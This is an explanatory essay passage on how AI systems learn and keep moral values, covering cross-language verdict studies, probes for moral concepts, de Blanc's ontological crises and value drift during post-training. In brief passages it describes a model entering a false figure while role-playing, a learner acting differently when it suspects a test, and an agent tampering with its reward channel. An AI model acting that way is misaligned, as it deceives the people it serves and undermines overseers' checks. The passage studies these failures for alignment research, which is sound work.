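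Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, compared models' moral verdicts in English and Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict went against the parents when the story was in English and in their favor when it was in Chinese. To find out why verdicts change, the researchers varied the language of the story separately from the language they told the model to reason in. They tested nine models in all four combinations, on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Each model's highest share of changed verdicts ranged from 16.2% to 36.5% across the nine models.

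On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted how often it condemned someone by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. Yet in most models the two changes reversed roughly similar numbers of individual verdicts. The shifts probably differ in size because changing the story's language reversed verdicts in both directions, so the reversals largely cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient.

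Li and colleagues also worked out which moral considerations, such as harm or loyalty, best predicted each model's verdicts. Their order of importance hardly changed between languages (the average correlation was 0.88). They conclude that the models kept the same priorities but applied them more harshly in some languages than in others. That is reassuring about the models' concepts, but the verdict in the girlfriend's case could still depend on the language.

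In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of 13 open models on dilemmas with those of speakers of six languages, who had judged the dilemmas in their own language. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, about 0.62 in Spanish and Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They scored higher in English than in Chinese even on a set of dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, though they did badly on those in every language. The explanations varied less than the verdicts. The researchers examined the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which mostly weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed more to duty.

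A low score in Hindi may mean that the models don't know what Hindi speakers value, or that they read Hindi poorly. The consistency test can't distinguish these, and it has two other limits. A model will pass if it misunderstands consent in the same way in every language, and it may fail even if it understands every word, because the closest words in two languages can differ in meaning. Most of the students in Beijing called spitting in the street *bu daode*, while few of those in Canada and Australia called it "immoral", so a model that gave the same answer for both words would be wrong about one of them. The test works best on questions about what to do, such as whether the parents should pay, because they depend less on any single word.

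### Looking for moral concepts inside a model

A teacher of an AI system can also look for the concept inside the model, using the same kind of probes that found the tiles of a game board in a network's activity. This is radical interpretation with access to the speaker's brain, so the teacher doesn't have to rely on what the model says about itself.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on small open models for six areas that some psychologists consider basic to morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about its area from neutral sentences on similar topics, which gave a direction in the model's activity that represents the area. Two such directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If a model represented all moral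 subjects in the same way, the average similarity would be close to 1. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of concepts unrelated to morality, so the models seem to represent the six areas as distinct but related. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found separate directions for such areas, which matched the distinctions that human labellers draw.

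Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set two areas against each other, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes distinguished these dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2%, but this did not show that the model knew what the nurse should do. Reblitz-Richardson calls detecting moral content "a low bar". The Tiv elders would have met this standard too, since they could tell that *Hamlet* raised questions about loyalty.

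Probes may also respond to something other than the concept they are meant to detect. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on five approaches to ethics, including rules, consequences and virtue, and later checks showed that the probes depended partly on surface features of the text. A probe for cruelty might similarly respond to words such as "scream". A teacher could test for this by training the probe on ordinary cases and trying it on hard ones, such as the man who lets his sister go on hoping because it amuses him.

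A failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is missing, either. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for similar approaches in two much larger models. Probe training failed so badly in 23 layers of one model that the researchers drew no conclusions from those layers.

### Predicting verdicts and being guided by them

A learner could pass nearly all of these checks by predicting what people will say about an act, without letting the value guide what it does. Similarly, an art forger may know better than most collectors what experts will accept as genuine, because he needs that knowledge to deceive them. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, so even good conduct doesn't settle whether the value guides the learner.

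Back-translation, questions about hard cases and comparisons between languages all test whether the learner understands a value. To find out whether it has adopted the value, the teacher has to watch what it does when acting on the value puts it at a disadvantage. The small model that answered that Dana should record the true waiting time, then entered a false one when it was playing Dana, would have passed any test limited to questions about its opinion.

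The most informative situations are those where people will approve of the wrong act because they don't know the facts. Suppose Ines signs the form for the extra blood, then leaves a message saying she has changed her mind, and only the learner hears it. A learner guided by her consent will stop, but one that aims for people's approval will go ahead, because everyone else will see the signed form and find nothing wrong.

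A learner that suspects a test may stop in either case. Researchers who can alter its internal activity could then make it represent the message as one that nobody else will ever hear and, separately, make it represent Ines as still willing. If only the second change affects what it does, her refusal was probably guiding it. If the first change is enough to make it go ahead, it was responding to what other people would find out. Both results depend on changing the right activity. A probe that had only learned to detect the word "message" would lead the researchers to alter the wrong thing.

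## Keeping a value intact when the learner's concepts change

A learner that passes every check may still lose the value later, because it keeps learning. People explain values in terms of things the learner already believes in, such as atoms, owners or souls, and the learner may one day adopt a better model of the world that lacks some of them. De Blanc named this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

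His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers specified temperature by how atoms move. They then replace the agent's physics with quantum theory, in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has its goal but can no longer work out which states of the world satisfy it.

Most learning does no such damage. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how AI systems may come to represent the world, distinguishes learning that a particular dog exists from concluding that there are no such things as dogs. It predicts that everyday concepts will mostly last, since even a much better system may find no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. We still recognise dogs much as the ancient Greeks did. Theoretical concepts are more likely to be replaced,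 as physicists have replaced most of what the Greeks believed about matter.

Some value concepts, such as pain and hunger, look like everyday concepts. Ownership is more like the pawn in chess, the essay's example of a concept people invent for a particular activity. A piece of wood is a pawn only because of the game, and a learner that became very good at predicting where objects end up might no longer need the concept of ownership.

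### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal into the new model automatically:

1. Write both ontologies as *finite state models*. Each lists the possible states of the world, the chance that an action will lead from one state to another, and what the agent's sensors show in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both.
2. Draw up two maps. One, φ, turns each new state into probabilities over the old states. The other, ψ, turns each old state into probabilities over the new ones.
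3. Use each model to predict the other. To test the old model, start from a new state, translate it with φ, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the answer back with ψ. Then compare the result with the new model's own prediction.
4. Adjust both maps until the predictions disagree as little as possible.
5. Score each new state by the average score of the old states it translates into.

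The total disagreement to minimise is:

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

Here *T*ˣ is the table of what action *x* does, *A* is the table of what the sensors show, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. The first goal in this table is his, and the other two apply his best map to different goals:

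| New position | Old position it translates into | Goal: the right end | Goal: the old third position | Goal: anywhere between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. An agent that wanted to stand at the old third position would now head for the fourth and value the third about half as much.

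The sensors can't distinguish the old second and third positions, so the maps have to be based on what happens next. One step right from the old third position leads to the right end, as it does from the new fourth. The new third is two steps from either end, which no old position was. It resembles the old second position when the agent steps right and the old third when the agent steps left, so the map splits it almost evenly between those two.

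Whether the agent should go to the fourth position depends on why someone chose the third. If she wanted the agent one step from the right-hand door, it should. If she wanted it under a lamp two steps from the left-hand door, it will walk past the lamp, and nothing in either model could correct it because its sensors don't register lamps. The goal of standing anywhere between the ends carries over almost perfectly, because the agent can see when it has met it.

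Many values lack such an observable mark. For example, a bribe can look just like a loan repayment when the envelope changes hands. Suppose the learner's old model distinguished the two, while its new model predicts almost everything else better but has a single state for both. The map might split that state evenly between bribe and repayment, and the learner would then treat every envelope as half a bribe.

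De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. This is sensible, since names are arbitrary, but it makes any two states interchangeable if they look the same and lead to the same results. If Ines agrees to give blood freely in one state and out of exhaustion in another, and never complains about either, the search could swap the two states without making any prediction worse.

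He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the ends of the corridor and fairly well for the old middle positions, which return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new third position returns to itself only 27.6% of the time.

De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and that the search becomes impractical for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the models divide time differently, or if they are continuous. Because of these gaps, the method is far from handling his own example of the atoms. He suggests that programmers could translate the goal into many possible models before they switch the agent on, but this would protect the goal only against discoveries they had allowed for.

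### Other ways to keep a goal attached to the world

An agent's sensors can stay the same while its theories change, so its designers could define its goal in terms of what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent described by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc objects that people want changes in the world, and that an agent with this goal may tamper with the channel instead. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth adds that people care about many things they will never perceive. For example, people may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

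Developers could also try to stop the learner's ontology from changing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises this possibility but suggests that it might seriously limit what a system could learn. A milder version would let the learner build any model, as long as it judged outcomes in its original concepts. People seem to do something similar. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms still enjoys apples, without having to decide which arrangements of atoms count as an apple. But a learner that predicted the future in terms of atoms would have to translate its predictions back into claims about apples before judging them, which is what de Blanc's map is for.

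A third possibility is to point to a value without defining it, for example by making the learner's goal whatever people mean by "kind". Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the appeal of this with a system built to make diamonds. Its designers could define diamond by carbon atoms, carbon by its six protons and protons by quarks, but physicists may yet find something more fundamental than quarks. It seems there ought to be a way to identify carbon to the system without settling what carbon is ultimately made of, just as people could identify water before chemistry.

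Wentworth thinks the main conceptual obstacle to giving AI systems human values is pointing to what those values are about. "Tree" points to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien could discover it because studying one tree reveals something about others. Concepts that are natural latents should be the easiest to point to. But suppose a woman wants ghosts to be happy. If a system adopts her picture of the world, it will act on her mistaken belief in ghosts, but if it keeps its own picture, her wish won't refer to anything.

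A value may survive the loss of a belief behind it. A family that lights lamps in the belief that its dead are watching may also value gathering together, remembering a grandmother, and doing as she asked. These reasons remain after the family learns that she isn't watching. Somebody still has to decide which of them the lamps were for, and the family may disagree.

The learner could ask people for a ruling. Wentworth describes how this can fail when a system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They would mark down a world whose news reports showed mass graves, but overlook a genocide that none of the pictures showed. The system might conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead won't help if they can't foresee the consequences or lack the concepts to understand the proposal. A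 premodern philosopher, for example, couldn't have given a useful ruling on genetic engineering. The learner would therefore do better to ask when it first doubts a concept, while it can still put the question in terms that people share.

### What George Eliot kept

De Blanc thought researchers should study how people reinterpret their own values. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example, because a believer's goals may suddenly seem obsolete. The novelist George Eliot was a fervent evangelical in her teens, but she lost her faith and by the age of 22 was refusing to go to church. The writer F. W. H. Myers recalled in 1881 that she had once told him in Cambridge that God was inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty "peremptory and absolute".

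In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Friedrich Nietzsche used George Eliot as his example of people who give up the Christian God and then cling all the more firmly to Christian morality. He thought she wasn't entitled to keep that morality. Christianity is a system, he argued, and its commands lose their authority without the God who issued them.

His objection is strong against a value such as keeping the Sabbath holy, which makes little sense without God. It is weaker against kindness, because Eliot still lived among people who could suffer. A duty to help them applied to the same cases as before, even if she needed a new reason for it.

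Marriage was more like the third position in the corridor. From 1854 Eliot lived with George Henry Lewes, who could not divorce his wife, and she regarded herself as married to him. Someone who thinks of marriage as a bond made before God would say that she wasn't, while someone who thinks of it as a lasting commitment between two people could say that she was. Most marriages around her were both, so earlier users of the word had rarely needed to choose between the two meanings.

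Her crisis was mild compared with that of de Blanc's agent, because she gave up God and the afterlife but kept the concepts of people, promises and pain. Nobody has yet had to work out what kindness requires in a world described only in terms of particles.

### Loyalty to a poorer ontology

A learner whose concepts had advanced far beyond ours would have to serve values that we had stated in much cruder terms. We can't give examples, because we can't describe options that nobody can think of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer therefore reverses the roles. He supposes that ants have somehow got people to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and imagines the memoirs those people might write.

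In one memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could have asked for that, so they carry on with their duties while colonies die of an infection. In another, people have more freedom but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters beside a colony. They breed anteaters on huge farms to release and kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, since they can't form the idea of an anteater farm.

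The 2022 essay *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* explains this kind of failure as a mismatch between the model of what people want in an agent's goal and the agent's separate model of the world. If the world model is much richer, the agent can find easy ways to satisfy the model in its goal. For example, an agent that recognised diamonds only by their general resemblance to other diamonds might fill the world with imitations.

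Restrictions prevent some of the harm in Conitzer's memoirs but also much of the help. People who are allowed only to give the ants information can tell them where food is but can't explain infection. People who are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't make a fungicide. People who hold the Ant Hill sacred colonise the galaxy to protect it and never ask whether the ants might have liked a different kind of hill on another planet.

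The last memoir comes closest to describing what most of us would call loyalty. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides to send ants travelling at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could grasp such options would no longer be like ants. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for them. Asad raised the same difficulty about Gellner's Berber tribesman.

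The difficulty would matter less if there were moral facts that didn't depend on anyone's concepts, because a far more intelligent system might discover them without our help. But Conitzer points out that these facts might not favour us. They could imply, for example, that it is right to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards.

Unlike ants, people have language. Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI will keep extending what we can understand, but he doubts that they will extend it to everything. He notes that after a century of quantum physics, we still have little intuitive grasp of it. But we can at least say in advance how we want a learner to treat us when it understands more than we do. We might ask it to explain each new option as well as it can, and to leave alone whatever it can't explain. We would give up some benefits, like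 the fungicides in the ant example, but we would have chosen to do so. The rule's weakness is that a misleading description could pass as an explanation. A learner could, for example, describe an anteater farm as a wildlife reserve.

### Whether value concepts survive further training

Developers already change models after teaching them. A language model first learns to predict text in *pretraining*, then goes through one or more rounds of post-training, any of which might alter its value concepts.

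Reblitz-Richardson found that the arrangement of the directions for the six moral areas in a small model settled early in pretraining, well before probes reached their full accuracy. A model about five times as large had a similar arrangement.

Post-training then changes the concepts by different amounts in different models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared seven models before and after post-training, scoring how clearly each model's activity distinguished posts about each of five moral areas from a baseline. Before post-training, every model distinguished all five areas, with scores between 0.16 and 0.71. Post-training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for care by 0.35 but lowered all five of Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 0.09 to 0.34. No score for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B changed by more than 0.14.

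The researchers measured each change at the layer where the concept had been clearest before post-training, so some of the lower scores may mean only that a concept had moved to another layer. They also tested how much the concepts affected the models' answers. The same relative push along a moral direction shifted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a moral questionnaire more than three times as much after post-training as before, but the Qwen models became two to four times less responsive. A concept can therefore persist through training while its influence on the model's answers grows or shrinks.

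Ordinary concepts seem steadier, at least in one kind of training. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the region of a model's activity that each concept occupied while the model was trained in mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning. Most regions barely moved, and a few became sharper at particular layers. But mathematical reasoning has little to do with fairness, so value concepts might move more in training that concerned them.

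The opinions that models express can change quickly during post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models at intervals during this process with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers set the models' positions, often very early. One Llama model became much more neutral about immigration when trained on real chatbot conversations, but more supportive when trained on artificial instructions instead. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed little, because both answers in a pair tended to take similar positions.

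In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could undo such a position. They first gave models survey answers typical of particular groups of Americans, such as Democrats or Republicans. A second round of training on a roughly balanced mixture of example answers could bring any of the tested models back to the middle. Training on pairs instead left the models close to where they had started unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. For some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance.

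An overwritten preference can also leave a trace that doesn't show in a model's answers. Some of the models first learned to favour Republican answers and, after two more training stages, favoured Democratic ones. When Liu and colleagues trained them on Republican answers again, 83% of their Democratic answers switched, compared with 28% for models that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. For models with only one later stage, the gap was smaller, at 37% against 26%. A teacher who replaces a bad value with a good one should test how easily the old one comes back.

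None of these experiments gave a model a new picture of the world, so they reveal little about how its values would fare in an ontological crisis. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* proposes a closer test. Researchers would train an agent to play Minetest, a game about mining and building with blocks, then change the rules to allow things that the agent's concepts don't cover. They would train a second agent on the new game, translate the first agent's goals into its terms, and watch what it did with them. They could also make the second agent far more capable than the first, to better approximate the gap between people and ants. Because they would have written both sets of rules, they could check each translation against the game itself, which Conitzer's Council had no way to do.
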